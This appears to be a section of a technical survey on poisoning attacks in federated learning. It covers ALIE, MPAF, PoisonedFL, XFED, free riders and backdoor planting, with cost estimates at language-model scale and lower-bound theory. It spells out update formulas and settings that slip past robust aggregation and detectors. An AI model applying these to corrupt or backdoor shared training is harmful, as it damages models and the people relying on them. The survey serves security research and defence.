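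A larger z, which takes no extra computation, would have helped ALIE as much as a search. Özfatura and colleagues' version of the formula gives a z of about 0.25 for 5 attackers among 25 workers. With that value, accuracy averaged 58% over the six rules for which they also tried other values. It averaged 47% with z = 0.5 and 46% with z = 1, compared with 49% for Min-Sum and 51% for Min-Max on the same rules.

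The attacker has to know how far the false updates can deviate before the aggregation rule excludes them. At z = 1.5, MultiKrum and Bulyan excluded every false update, and accuracy returned to about 87%. A search avoids guessing z, but its constraint may not match what the rule accepts. When workers held differing data, accuracy stayed at 87% when Min-Max attacked MultiKrum and at 82% when it attacked Bulyan, probably because a few unusual honest workers increased the largest pairwise distance well beyond what those rules accept.

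This sensitivity also affects tests of defences. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) fixes z at 1.5 in its experiments. If its setting resembles that of Özfatura and colleagues, a distance-based rule could pass the test and still be vulnerable to a smaller shift.

The network is so small that the timings are a poor guide to larger models, for which counting operations is safer. ALIE needs about four times as much arithmetic as IPM but took only 9% longer. Min-Max needs roughly 1,900 operations per parameter with 20 honest workers, and it ran at about 4 × 10¹⁰ operations per second, hundreds of times below the chip's capacity. Most of the time probably went to starting many small calculations and moving data.

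### Optimising the whole update

Min-Max and Min-Sum search for a single number. The attack in *Good Gradients Poison Your Model* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts every entry of the false update by gradient descent. This doesn't require training the model, because the function being minimised depends only on the false update's angle and distance from the previous round's aggregate. Computing its gradient takes a few vector operations. The attack keeps the angle below one limit and the distance above another, then flips the signs of some entries.

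Each step takes roughly 20 operations per parameter for each attacking worker, so total computation grows as d times the number of attackers times the number of steps. At 100 steps, this would come to about 2,000 operations per parameter per attacker. Zhao and colleagues report no running time. If the attackers start from genuine gradients of their own, each gradient adds C, which on a large model is far more computation than the optimisation requires.

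In their MNIST and CIFAR-10 simulations, the server selected 100 of the 1,000 workers in each round. On MNIST, the optimised attack raised the error rate to 69% under the trimmed mean and 38% under the median, while ALIE left both at about 5%. On CIFAR-10 under MultiKrum, the error rate was 83% with ALIE and 46% with the optimised attack. Two newer defences, FLAME and RoseAgg, limited the optimised attack's error rate on CIFAR-10 to 18% and 20%. As with HSA and DHSA, more computation did not reliably produce more damage.

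### The cost at language-model scale

Suppose an attacker has the updates of 20 honest workers, each of which processes 500,000 tokens per update. By the six-operations rule, an honest gradient takes 3,000,000 operations per parameter. The attacks compare as follows:

| Attack | Operations per parameter | Share of C |
|---|---|---|
| IPM | 21 | 0.0007% |
| ALIE | 83 | 0.003% |
| Min-Max, 20 trials | about 1,900 | 0.06% |
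| Zhao and colleagues, 100 steps | about 2,000 per attacker | 0.07% |

The searches that took several times C on ResNet-20 are negligible here. An honest worker's cost per parameter grows with the amount of text. The attacker works only on finished updates, which have one number per parameter whether they summarise a thousand tokens or a billion. For ALIE, the ratio is

(4h + 3) / 6T

where T is the number of tokens behind one update. Doubling the batch halves the ratio, and so does doubling the number of local steps. In a run like Covenant-72B, where 30 local steps bring C to about 71 million operations per parameter, ALIE with 20 honest updates would take about one part in 850,000 of C.

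Adding workers has the opposite effect, because the attacker has more updates to process while each honest worker's task stays the same. At 500,000 tokens per update, the pairwise distances in Min-Max would reach C with about 1,400 honest workers, and ALIE would reach it with about 750,000. C is much smaller in federated learning on phones. In the digit-recognition example of McMahan and colleagues, C was 72,000 operations per parameter. With 1,000 honest workers, the pairwise distances would take about 21 C, compared with 0.06 C for ALIE.

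For a large language model, obtaining the other workers' updates takes much longer than computing the attack. With 72 billion parameters and 20 honest updates, ALIE needs about 6 × 10¹² operations, or 6 milliseconds on a machine that sustains 10¹⁵ operations per second. The 20 updates, uncompressed at two bytes per number, total 2.9 terabytes and would take more than six hours to download at one gigabit per second.

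## Attacks by workers who see only their own data or none

A limited-knowledge attacker does not know the mean of the honest workers' updates, which shows where training is heading, or their spread, which shows how far a false update can stray. The attacks in this section instead use gradients computed on the attacker's own data, past versions of the shared model, or a direction the attacker chooses in advance.

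### Estimating honest updates from controlled workers

Baruch and colleagues designed ALIE for an attacker whose workers see only their own data. Each of the attacker's f workers computes an honest update, and the attacker uses the mean and standard deviation of those f updates as estimates of the values for all workers. Computing the gradients takes f·C in total, the same as if these workers had taken part honestly. The formula adds 4f + 3 operations per parameter. Baruch and colleagues used this version of the attack to measure accuracy losses on CIFAR-10.

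The mean of f updates is typically about 1/√f as far from the true mean as a single update is. With six controlled workers in the running example, that error is 408, four times the length of the gradient itself. The attack still works because the error points in a random direction. If the attacker multiplies its estimate by −2, the inner product with the true gradient is still −20,000, give or take about 80. The error does use up leeway, since the false update now lies 870 from the honest mean instead of 300, but Krum would still choose it. Even a single gradient would be enough if the attacker multiplied it by −0.5, which needs a leeway of 0.52.

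The estimate is accurate only if the attacker's data resemble everyone else's, as Baruch and colleagues assume. They limited their shifts to 1.5 standard deviations to leave room for estimation errors. That is below the 1.75 their formula gives for their 50-worker example, but well above the 0.6 it gives for their MNIST experiment, which had 12 attackers among 51 workers. The attack still worked in that experiment, so it does not seem to need precise estimates.

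### Recycling the shared model

A worker can recover the last aggregated step from two successive shared models with one subtraction per parameter. Free riders were among the first attackers studied using this method. They are useful evidence about how to make an update look plausible, because they only want the server to accept their updates.

Lin, Du and Liu (2019), in *Free-riders in Federated Learning*, tested three ways to fake an update without data:

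- random numbers within a chosen range
- the last difference between shared models, which they call delta weights
- the same difference with random noise added

They trained a two-layer network on MNIST with 100 workers, one of them a free rider. An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, should reconstruct unusual updates badly. But it missed an update of very small random numbers because it reconstructed that update better than any honest one. DAGMM, a more elaborate detector that also models how the compressed updates cluster, caught the random updates. Early in training, though, it missed the recycled difference when the server applied only 30% of each average step. It also missed the recycled difference with noise added.

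The noise helps because averaging removes most of the random variation in honest updates. In the running example, the average of 20 honest updates has a length of about 245, while a single honest update has a length of 1,005. A free rider can add the missing length with random numbers. Lin and colleagues added each update's standard deviation to DAGMM's inputs, and the improved detector caught a lone free rider in all these cases. When 20 of the 100 workers were free riders, no threshold completely separated them from the honest workers.

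Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi (2021), in *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning*, studied an even simpler method: the free rider returns the model it received, with or without noise. They proved, using a simplified model of local training, that federated averaging still converges in expectation to the model the honest workers would have trained alone. If free riders have a share p of the total weight, the server computes

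x(t+1) = x(t) + (1 − p) · (average honest change)

Training takes smaller steps in the same direction. Recycled differences also do little harm under plain averaging, because they add p times the previous step, which is the formula for momentum.

In experiments with five honest workers, Fraboni and colleagues let free riders claim 15%, 50% or 90% of the training data. Final accuracy was similar in every case, but at 90% the loss fell so slowly that training could not converge in a reasonable number of rounds.

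An update that requires no training can therefore be plausible without being harmful. It adds no new information, and averaging it with honest updates only dilutes them. But the effect depends on the aggregation rule. In the running example, returning the model unchanged amounts to an update of zero, which lies only 100 from the honest mean. Krum would select it over every honest update, and the model would stop changing.

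Free riders can also start by training honestly. Nakamura (2026), in *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns*, studied organisations that do so for two rounds and then stop. Each worker reports to the server how often each weight in one layer changed by more than the average during local training. An existing detector compares the totals of these counts over all rounds, so the honest rounds mask the later ones. Even a version that used only the current round's counts caught no free riders who recycled model differences on CIFAR-10, when one worker in ten was a free rider and workers held differing data.

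Nakamura also devised a better disguise, in which the free rider divides the recycled difference into as many small steps as honest training would take, adds a little noise to each, and derives false counts from them. This takes a few operations per parameter for each pretended step, far fewer than computing a gradient takes.

His detector works because the server also has the past models, so it can compute the counts that a recycled difference would produce and look for workers whose counts resemble them. The detector's average F1 score, which penalises both missed free riders and false alarms and is at most 1, was at least 0.90 in 39 of 40 settings. When there were no free riders, it wrongly flagged 9% to 10% of honest workers. Nakamura leaves open whether it would catch a free rider that learns to forge the counts from its own honest rounds.

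A saboteur can reverse the recycled difference instead of repeating it. Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, call this the history attack:

v = −λ · (x(t) − x(t−1))

The attack takes two operations per parameter. It resembles IPM but uses last round's aggregate instead of this round's honest mean. With λ set to a million, it reduced models trained with plain averaging to random guessing when attackers added fake workers equal to 1% of the genuine ones. Under the trimmed mean, with 10% fake workers, it reduced the accuracy of a classifier of shopping records by at most 4%.

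Cao and Gong suspect that the pushes cancel out from round to round. This is likely given the formula, because if a push reverses a parameter's movement, the next difference has the opposite sign and the attacker's next push undoes the last one.

### Pushing the same way every round

A robust rule limits the damage in one round, so the attacker does more harm by making the damage accumulate over many rounds. Cao and Gong's main experiments had 1,000 genuine and 100 fake workers, and the trimmed mean discarded the 100 highest and 100 lowest values. If all the fake values are extremely low, the rule discards them along with the 100 highest genuine values. If the genuine values follow a bell curve, the average of the remaining values is about 0.2 standard deviations too low, however extreme the fake values are.

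Over 500 rounds, shifts of that size in one direction would add up to almost 100 standard deviations if nothing opposed them. If the direction were random in each round, they would typically add up to about 4.

MPAF keeps the direction fairly steady by choosing a bad model w′ in advance, such as one with random parameters, and pulling the shared model towards it:

v = λ · (w′ − x(t))

MPAF also takes two operations per parameter and needs no training data. Under the trimmed mean, it reduced the shopping classifier's accuracy by 32% with 10% fake workers and by 49% with 25%. Raising λ above 1 hardly changed the result, as expected, because the trimmed mean ignores how extreme a discarded value is.

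The malicious updates are easy to spot by their length, so Cao and Gong also tested a server that shortened long updates before applying the trimmed mean. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the server reached at most 68% accuracy under attack, compared with 85% without an attack. A stricter limit on length weakened the attack but also shortened honest updates and made the model less accurate.

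MPAF's direction is not steady, because its push on a parameter changes sign whenever the parameter passes its target. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, found that more than 35% of the signs flipped from one round to the next. Their attack, PoisonedFL, draws a random sign for each parameter at the start and keeps it throughout training. The attacker does not need to know the gradient, because moving far enough in almost any fixed direction ruins a model.

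The attacker then uses the past models to set the size of the push. It subtracts a rescaled copy of its own last update from the last aggregated step and uses the remainder to estimate the relative sizes of honest changes. It also checks whether the shared model has moved in the chosen direction over the past 50 rounds. If the signs agree no more often than chance, the server has probably been filtering out the false updates, and the attacker makes them smaller. All this takes about a dozen operations per parameter.

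Xie, Fang and Gong tested PoisonedFL on five datasets with plain averaging and eight defences, adding one fake worker for every five genuine ones. The attack raised the error rate by 16 to 91 points and left the model close to random guessing, or worse, in 29 of the 45 cases. A server could look for workers whose signs never change, but the attacker can flip a small share of the signs at random each round without weakening the attack much. Unlike a recycled difference, the sign pattern is secret, so the server cannot compute it from past models.

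*XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) found PoisonedFL much weaker than Xie, Fang and Gong did. With 20% malicious workers, the attack lowered an MNIST model's accuracy by 84 points under plain averaging but by only 3 to 14 points under nine defences. Shorter training may explain part of the disagreement, because it gives a steady drift less time to accumulate. Some of the runs in *XFED* lasted only about 250 rounds, while Xie, Fang and Gong trained on MNIST for roughly 2,500.

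XFED itself is an attack for workers who cannot communicate with each other, such as phones infected by the same malware. Each worker trains honestly and then adds a push:

v = φ − μ · φ/‖φ‖

Here φ is the worker's local model after training, and v is the false model it returns. The attacker pushes the model from φ towards zero. Because all local models in a round start from the same shared model, the attackers push in nearly the same direction without communicating. The attack is close to MPAF with an all-zero model as the target.

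The attacker sets μ from the median and variability of each parameter's past changes in the shared model. This takes roughly 8 operations per parameter for each stored round, a small addition to the C needed for honest training. Storage could be a bigger problem on a large model, since 250 past changes for 72 billion parameters would fill 36 terabytes at two bytes per number.

On MNIST, XFED lowered accuracy by 79 to 81 points under four of the nine defences, by 36 under a fifth, and by 12 to 15 under the median, the trimmed mean and MultiKrum. The weaker result under MultiKrum fits the running example. If the attacker estimated μ from earlier, undisturbed rounds, its update would combine a push about 700 long with the usual noise of a single worker. The update would lie about 1,220 from the honest mean, so Krum would choose an honest update instead.

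The ninth defence, FLTrust, limited XFED to 7 points and the other attacks on MNIST to no more than 8. It compares each update with one that the server computes from its own trusted data. Mouri and colleagues recommend FLTrust when the server has such data, but found that a skewed sample of trusted data can itself reduce accuracy.

### Training on a malicious objective

Sending gradients in a fixed direction can ruin a model but cannot make it learn a specific mistake. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) trained a clothing classifier with ten workers, one of which tried to make the model label a particular sandal as a sneaker.

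Their simplest attack took about 1/6,000 of C. The malicious worker ran five training steps on that one image, while each honest worker made five passes over about 6,000 images. The malicious worker then multiplied the resulting change by ten to offset the averaging. After three rounds, the shared model confidently mislabelled the sandal but was still accurate on other images. Without the multiplication, the attack also got past the coordinate-wise median in 11 of 14 rounds.

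A server that tested each update separately would have noticed, because the false update alone made the model much less accurate. Bhagoji and colleagues therefore added two terms to the attacker's objective:

minimise λ · L(target) + L(own data) + ρ · ‖δ − δ̄‖

L(target) is the loss on the chosen mistake, L(own data) is the honest training loss, δ is the attacker's update, and δ̄ is the other workers' average update from the previous round, which the attacker can work out from past models. Honest workers also minimise L(own data), so doing it properly takes about as much computation as honest training. With this objective, the update passed an accuracy check in 10 of 15 rounds.

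The best version, alternating minimisation, switches between the two goals. It takes a step towards the mistake, enlarges that step, and then takes ten steps to reduce the honest loss and the distance penalty. The malicious worker trained for ten epochs while the honest ones trained for five, so it needed about 2C if an epoch means the same amount of work for both. Its updates passed the accuracy check in almost every round, and their distances from honest updates overlapped with the distances between honest updates. Krum chose the malicious update in 26 of 40 rounds.

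Nearly all the computation in this attack goes toward disguising it. The attacker can also use past models to predict where the honest workers will move the model. If it starts its training from that prediction, the model learns the mistake sooner. By the third round, the model's confidence in the wrong label was 89% with this correction and 34% without it.

Baruch and colleagues planted a more general backdoor, triggered by a bright square in the corner of an image. In each round, the attackers used their own workers to estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest workers' values. They then trained a backdoored model on 1,000 marked images and limited each parameter to within 0.2 standard deviations of the estimated mean. All 12 attackers used the same model. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked on 81% to 95% of marked images under the robust rules but on only 7% under plain averaging,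 which diluted it. Under the robust rules, accuracy on ordinary images fell from 59.6% to between 52% and 56%, a drop that might go unnoticed if the server had no earlier model for comparison.

The table compares the main attacks. The compute figures for attacks that need no training are based on an honest update of 72,000 operations per parameter, as in the digit-recognition example of McMahan and colleagues. The MNIST results come from Mouri and colleagues, who tested the attacks against nine defences with 20% malicious workers.

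| Attack | Knowledge needed | Cost per attacking worker | Kind of harm | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIE with estimated mean and spread | Data like the honest workers' | About C | Lower accuracy | 2 to 11 points on MNIST |
| Free riding with a returned model | Current shared model | Under 0.001 C | Slower training | Similar final accuracy, even with 90% of the data claimed by free riders |
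| History attack | Last two shared models | Under 0.001 C | Lower accuracy | At most 4% on shopping records, trimmed mean, 10% fake workers |
| MPAF | Current shared model | Under 0.001 C | Lower accuracy | 32% in the same test; 3 to 6 points on MNIST |
| PoisonedFL | Past shared models | Under 0.001 C | Lower accuracy | 3 to 14 points on MNIST; 16 to 91 in its designers' tests |
| XFED | Own data and past shared models | Slightly over C | Lower accuracy | 7 to 81 points on MNIST |
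| Enlarged update trained on one image | The target image | About C/6,000 | One chosen mistake | Succeeded by the third round under averaging, but an accuracy check would expose it |
| Alternating minimisation | Own data, the target image and past shared models | About 2C | One chosen mistake | Krum chose it in 26 of 40 rounds |

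## Lower bounds on the attacker's computation

The most efficient attacks described so far take two operations per parameter. This is an upper bound on the computation an attacker needs, since someone may find a method that takes fewer operations. A lower bound would show that every attack takes at least a certain amount of computation. How high that bound can be depends on what the attacker is assumed to know and what counts as harm.

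### Writing the update

The weakest bound holds without any assumptions. An update consists of d numbers, so writing it down takes on the order of d operations. For a language model whose workers process 500,000 tokens per update, this is about one three-millionth of C.

Compression further lowers the minimum computation an attacker must do. If the protocol has each worker send only 1% of the gradient's entries, the attacker has a hundredth as many numbers to write. An honest worker still does almost as much computation as before, because it has to compute the whole gradient before it can choose which entries to send.

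The bound is nearly tight. The history attack takes only two operations per parameter and can ruin a model trained with plain averaging, so no bound much above d can hold for every attacker and aggregation rule. Proving a higher bound requires excluding such attacks, for example by assuming the attacker has no access to past models or by defining harm more narrowly.

### Guessing a direction

Suppose the attacker knows nothing about the gradient g and sends a vector in a random direction u. The chance that u points even slightly against g is tiny in high dimension:

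P(cos(u, g) < −c) ≤ exp(−d·c²/2)

With a million parameters, a random direction typically has a cosine of about ±0.001 with the gradient. The probability that its cosine is −0.01 or lower is at most e⁻⁵⁰, which is less than 2 × 10⁻²². Even a cosine of −0.01 would be a weak attack, since an honest update in the million-coordinate example has a cosine of +0.10. The probability of guessing a direction with a cosine of −0.10 or lower is below 10⁻²¹⁷¹.

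Testing guessed directions does not make guessing worthwhile. To test a guess, the attacker has to measure the loss after a small step in that direction. This takes a forward pass, which is about a third of the computation of a gradient on the same data. With the computation needed for about three tests, the attacker could instead compute the gradient, which gives the steepest direction.

The bound covers only first-order harm, the part of the loss change that depends on the inner product. A more accurate formula for a step of size γ along v is

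change in loss ≈ −γ⟨g, v⟩ + ½γ²·vᵀHv

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. For a random v the first term averages zero. The second averages ½γ²‖v‖² times the mean curvature over all directions, which is positive near a minimum. Random noise therefore raises the loss there without any knowledge of the gradient, and a long enough random vector wrecks a plain average for a few operations per parameter.

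A robust rule limits the length of the noise an attacker can send, and a single random vector of ordinary length does roughly as much second-order harm as one honest worker's sampling noise. The attacker can do more harm by sending the same random vector repeatedly. If nothing counteracts the displacement, it grows t-fold over t rounds and the second-order term grows t²-fold, whereas fresh random vectors would increase that term only t-fold. Over 500 rounds, the repeated vector therefore does 500 times as much harm as fresh ones.

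The guessing bound applies to each round separately, so it does not limit an attack spread over hundreds of rounds. This probably helps explain the success of PoisonedFL, which keeps one random pattern of signs throughout training.

### Learning the direction from gradients

An attacker that does want to push against the gradient has to find out where it points. A short calculation gives the number of gradients this takes. It is a calculation from idealised assumptions, not a published theorem:

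- Each honest gradient is the true mean μ plus independent Gaussian noise that is equally strong in every direction.
- The noise dominates, meaning that an honest gradient's typical distance s from the mean is much larger than the length of μ.
- Before the attacker computes anything, every direction of μ is equally likely.
- The attacker learns about μ only from honest gradients that it computes itself, at a price of C each.

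The attacker averages m gradients. The average, ḡ, still contains μ at full length, but its noise has shrunk to s/√m. The attacker then sends v = −a·ḡ for some multiple a. The inner product of v with μ is about −a‖μ‖², and v lies about a·s/√m from the honest mean. A leeway of z allows a distance of z·s, so the largest admissible multiple is a = z√m, and

⟨v, μ⟩ ≈ −z√m · ‖μ‖²

An honest update has an average inner product of ‖μ‖² with μ. To cancel one honest update's progress, the attacker needs z√m = 1, or

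m ≈ 1/z²

The attacker needs one gradient at z = 1, about eleven at z = 0.3, and ten thousand at z = 0.01. Averaging helps because it reduces noise that would otherwise use up the leeway, but the benefit grows only with the square root of m.

Under these assumptions, no other way of combining the m gradients does better than averaging them. Because the noise is Gaussian, the average ḡ contains all the information about μ in the gradients. Given ḡ, all directions at the same angle to it are equally likely, because the noise and the starting assumption are both the same in every direction. The expected value of μ therefore points along ḡ. For any v the attacker might send, the expected inner product with μ equals the inner product of v with that expected value. Among vectors of a given length, the one pointing opposite to ḡ makes this lowest.

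That argument applies to the average over all possible directions of μ. An attacker that favours one direction may do better when μ points that way, but it loses as much on the others.

The formula needs a correction when the leeway is small. Let r be the length of μ divided by s. The update −ḡ lies 2μ away from the honest mean even before noise, so the exact requirement is

m = 1 / (z² − 4r²)

In the million-coordinate example r is 0.1, and the attacker needs 20 gradients at z = 0.3 instead of 11. At z = 0.2 or below, no number of gradients is enough, because the leeway is too small even for an attacker that knows μ exactly. The figure of ten thousand gradients applies only to much noisier training, with r well below 0.005. A defender who quadruples the batch size doubles r, and at a given leeway, a large enough r makes cancellation impossible however many gradients the attacker computes.

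Attackers can share the computation by pooling their gradients. If f malicious workers each compute one gradient, as honest workers would, then m = f and they need a leeway of only 1/√f. For example, 100 attackers can cancel 100 honest updates at z = 0.1, with each attacker doing no more computation than an honest worker. The limited-knowledge attackers of Baruch and colleagues also pool their own gradients to estimate the honest mean.

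How much harm the attacker needs depends on the aggregation rule. If the rule averages every update, the false updates must cancel all the honest ones to stall training. That requires z√m = h/f, which multiplies the number of gradients needed by (h/f)². With 14 honest workers and 6 attackers, the factor is 5.4, or about 60 gradients at z = 0.3 when noise dominates. Krum outputs a single update, so if it chooses a false one, even a weak reversed gradient moves the model uphill, though more slowly. The 1/z² formula therefore gives the number of gradients needed for a fixed amount of harm. An attack that uses fewer is weaker but does not necessarily fail.

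### How the assumptions fail

Access to past versions of the shared model undermines the calculation most. Under plain averaging with a constant step size, the difference between the current model and the one from 100 rounds ago is the sum of the last 100 aggregated steps. With 100 honest workers, that difference combines 10,000 honest gradients, and the attacker obtains it with one subtraction per parameter instead of computing 10,000 gradients at C each. Few real protocols withhold past models from participants, but the older gradients are useful only if the gradient has changed slowly. A full-knowledge attacker does not need this condition, since it can average the current round's h honest updates with h operations per parameter.

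Knowing the gradient's structure also reduces the computation an attacker needs. If the attacker knows that μ lies in a given k-dimensional subspace, it can discard all the noise outside that subspace. This multiplies the length of the noise by √(k/d) and the number of gradients needed by k/d. With a million parameters and a 10,000-dimensional subspace, the attacker needs a hundredth as many gradients, as long as the remaining noise still dominates. Uneven noise also helps, because the attacker can give less weight to the noisiest coordinates.

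Finally, the calculation counts gradients, not operations, and an attacker may be able to estimate the direction without computing full gradients, for example by using a smaller model trained on similar data or by computing the gradient for only some of the layers. To turn the 1/z² formula into a bound on operations, someone would have to prove that no such shortcut works. Using a smaller batch does not help the attacker, because halving the batch halves the computation but doubles the variance of the noise.

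### NP-hard attacks

Some results from complexity theory sound much stronger. Several versions of optimal data poisoning, in which the attacker alters training examples instead of updates, are NP-hard. This means they are at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in polynomial time. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem.

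*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who flips labels so that a linear classifier can fit the altered data and mislabel one chosen target. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether the attacker can succeed with fewer than a given number of flips.

The proof reduces the problem of finding a smallest vertex cover, which is NP-hard, to a poisoning problem. A vertex cover is a set of vertices that touches every edge of a graph. Gupta and colleagues turn each vertex into a training example with a negative label. Each edge becomes a positive example that combines its two endpoints with one extra feature, and the target has only the extra feature. Forcing the target to be negative makes the extra feature count against every edge example. For each edge, the attacker must therefore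 flip the label of at least one endpoint or of the edge itself, and flipping an endpoint is never worse than flipping the edge. The smallest set of flips therefore has the same size as the smallest vertex cover.

*Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers a related problem, in which an attacker controls one agent's behaviour and wants a second agent, which learns alongside it, to adopt a chosen policy. It is NP-hard to decide whether any behaviour of the first agent achieves this, even without looking for the best one.

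*On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (2022) states that the optimal attack on a bagging ensemble, a group of models that train on random subsets of the data and vote, is NP-hard, but its proof does not establish this. The proof rewrites the attack as an integer programme, a type of problem known to be hard, which shows only that the attack is no harder than integer programming. A proof of hardness would have to express every instance of some hard problem as an attack.

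### Why hardness of the optimum protects so little

NP-hardness means that no polynomial-time algorithm finds the exact best attack on every dataset, unless P = NP. But an attacker doesn't need the best attack, and a good one may still be easy to find on a typical dataset. Papers that prove hardness often also give a way to find one. Gupta and colleagues built a tool that computes upper and lower bounds on the minimum number of label flips an attack needs, and it ran efficiently on many of 15 public datasets. On a dataset of handwritten digits, it found that changing two labels out of thousands could make the model classify a particular 0 as a 4. Each upper bound corresponds to an attack that works but may use more flips than necessary.

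Attackers can also solve small problems exactly. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) computes provably optimal attacks, including one that alters 50 training labels in a regression on medical data, and notes that exact solutions are often infeasible for larger problems. Attackers can use approximations in those cases.

Some attackers do not optimise anything. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) notes that finding the best poisons is typically equivalent to an NP-complete problem, but that an attacker can instead apply a fixed alteration to some inputs and their labels. *The Hammer and the Nut* (Cinà, Biggio and colleagues, 2021) observes that, under particular conditions, attackers of linear classifiers can avoid the computationally intensive optimisation used in earlier attacks.

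That optimisation takes a lot of computation because it has two levels. The attacker chooses the poisoned data, but to evaluate each choice it has to work out which model the victim would train on that data. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, add a second objective, reducing the risk of detection. They expect stealth to make an attack more demanding, mainly because each poisoned example is less effective and the attacker has to poison more of them. Their attack got past the defences they tested, even though the attacker did not know which defence the victim used.

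An attacker that sends updates directly faces a much easier problem. It can choose any vector, and it does not need to predict the result of a whole training run to do harm in one round. If harm is the inner product with the gradient and the server limits the distance from the honest mean, the optimal false update for an attacker that knows both is

v = μ − z·s · g/‖g‖

Against the coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean, the attacker can treat each coordinate separately and send an extreme value on the harmful side, which takes a few operations per parameter. The hardness proofs do not apply here because they depend on discrete choices, such as which labels to flip. An attacker whose updates must come from real training data would face something closer to the two-level problem.

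### Polynomial-time attacks on any learner

Even where optimal poisoning is hard, polynomial-time attacks can come close to what an attacker with unlimited computation could achieve. In *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) asked whether a learning algorithm could be safe only because attacks on it take too long to compute, and their answer for poisoning was largely negative.

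Their theorem covers any deterministic polynomial-time learner that trains on M randomly drawn examples. Take some bad property of the finished model, such as an error on a particular input, which arises with probability p when nobody interferes. A polynomial-time attacker can raise that probability to any chosen q below 1 by replacing, on average, at most

(2/p) · √(M · ln(2/(1 − q)))

examples. All the replacements carry correct labels, and the attacker decides on each example without seeing later ones. With a million examples, raising the probability from 50% to 99% takes at most about 9,200 replacements, under 1% of the data. From a starting probability of 1%, the formula gives about 460,000, nearly half the data.

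The attacker handles the examples in order. At each one, it estimates the chance of the bad outcome by repeatedly drawing random data for the rest of the sequence and training the model. It replaces the example only if some substitute would raise that chance by at least a threshold of roughly p/√M, or if the real example would lower it by that much. Each upward substitution moves the chance closer to 1 by at least the threshold, so there can be only about √M/p of them. The examples left alone each change the chance by less than the threshold, and these changes mostly cancel out.

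Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, improved the dependence on p. Their attacker makes a substitution when it would multiply the chance of the bad outcome by a certain factor, instead of adding a fixed amount. This matters when the chance is small, because a step from 1% to 2% is then as valuable as one from 40% to 80%. To reach probability 1 − δ, the attacker changes on the order of

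√(M · ln(1/(p·δ)))

examples, which matches, up to a constant factor, the best that even an attacker with unlimited computation can guarantee. In an idealised version where the attacker knows each chance exactly, their argument gives an average of at most √(2M·ln(1/p)) changes. From a starting probability of 1%, that is about 3,000 of a million examples, compared with 460,000 under the earlier theorem.

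In the same work, Etesami and colleagues proved lower bounds on an attacker's computation, but only for restricted attackers. An attacker needs exponentially many queries if it chooses them all in advance or tests only sequences close to the original one.

For example, suppose the attacker wants to bring the number of ones in a random million-bit string below average. The string typically has about 500 ones too many or too few. If it has 500 too many, flipping about 500 of the ones to zeros is enough. But flipping 500 randomly chosen bits changes the count by only about 22, because flips in opposite directions cancel. As with guessing a gradient, good solutions are nearby, but random search almost never finds them. The polynomial-time attack succeeds because the attacker uses the answers to earlier queries and asks about complete random continuations, most of which are far from the original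 string.

### From poisoned data to false updates

Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2019), in *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks*, extended the approach to learning with several participants, including federated learning in which workers send updates. If the attacker controls f of n participants, it can raise the probability of a bad property from p to about

p^(1 − f/n)

in polynomial time. Control of half the participants raises a 1% chance to 10%. With a tenth of them, the chance rises only to 1.6%. The theorem guarantees that some group of f participants has this power, not that every group does. It also has a version for attackers that must keep each message statistically close to an honest one, and the gain is then smaller.

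The attacker uses rejection sampling. On a malicious participant's turn, it draws an honest-looking message and simulates the rest of training. It sends the message if the simulated run ends with the bad property, and otherwise draws again. An honest participant could have sent any message the attacker sends, so checking messages one at a time would not reveal the attack.

A polynomial-time attack can still take a lot of computation, measured in units of C. Simulating a run with 20 workers and 10,000 rounds from the start takes 200,000 C, because the attacker has to do every worker's computation. If the bad property has a 1% chance, the attacker needs about 100 simulations, or 20 million C, before it can send its first update. Later updates take less computation because less of the run remains and the chance has usually risen. The running-time bound that Mahloujifar and Mahmoody prove for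 their own attack grows as M¹², which is 10³⁶ for a thousand examples, before any other factors. That is a loose upper bound for one algorithm, and faster ones may exist.

The attacker also needs a way to draw samples that resemble each participant's data. Mahloujifar and colleagues defend this assumption by analogy with cryptography, where researchers deliberately define security against an adversary who has anything that might leak.

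These theorems rule out any proof that poisoning always takes more than polynomial time, because a polynomial-time attack exists for every learner with some initial chance of failure. They do not rule out a lower bound of, say, 1,000 C for a particular system, which would matter to someone deciding whether an attack is practical.

### A task where limited computation weakens the attacker

Cryptography shows that computational limits can protect a system even when unlimited attackers would always succeed. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea to machine learning. Its attacker acts after training and slightly alters an input so that the classifier mislabels it. The paper constructs a task where polynomial-time attackers cannot find such inputs. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody had earlier shown that such attackers can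 succeed when the features are statistically independent and the attacker may change a small share of them.

Garg and colleagues start from any task with a vulnerable classifier and attach a digital signature to every input. The new classifier checks the signature first and rejects the input if the signature is invalid. An attacker that alters the content needs a new valid signature, and forging one takes more than polynomial time under standard cryptographic assumptions. An attacker with unlimited computation can find one by exhaustive search. Because the signature is short, replacing it still counts as a small change to the input, so the unlimited attacker succeeds about as often as it did against the original classifier. They suggest building such short signatures from exponentially hard one-way functions, which are easy to compute but take exponential time to invert.

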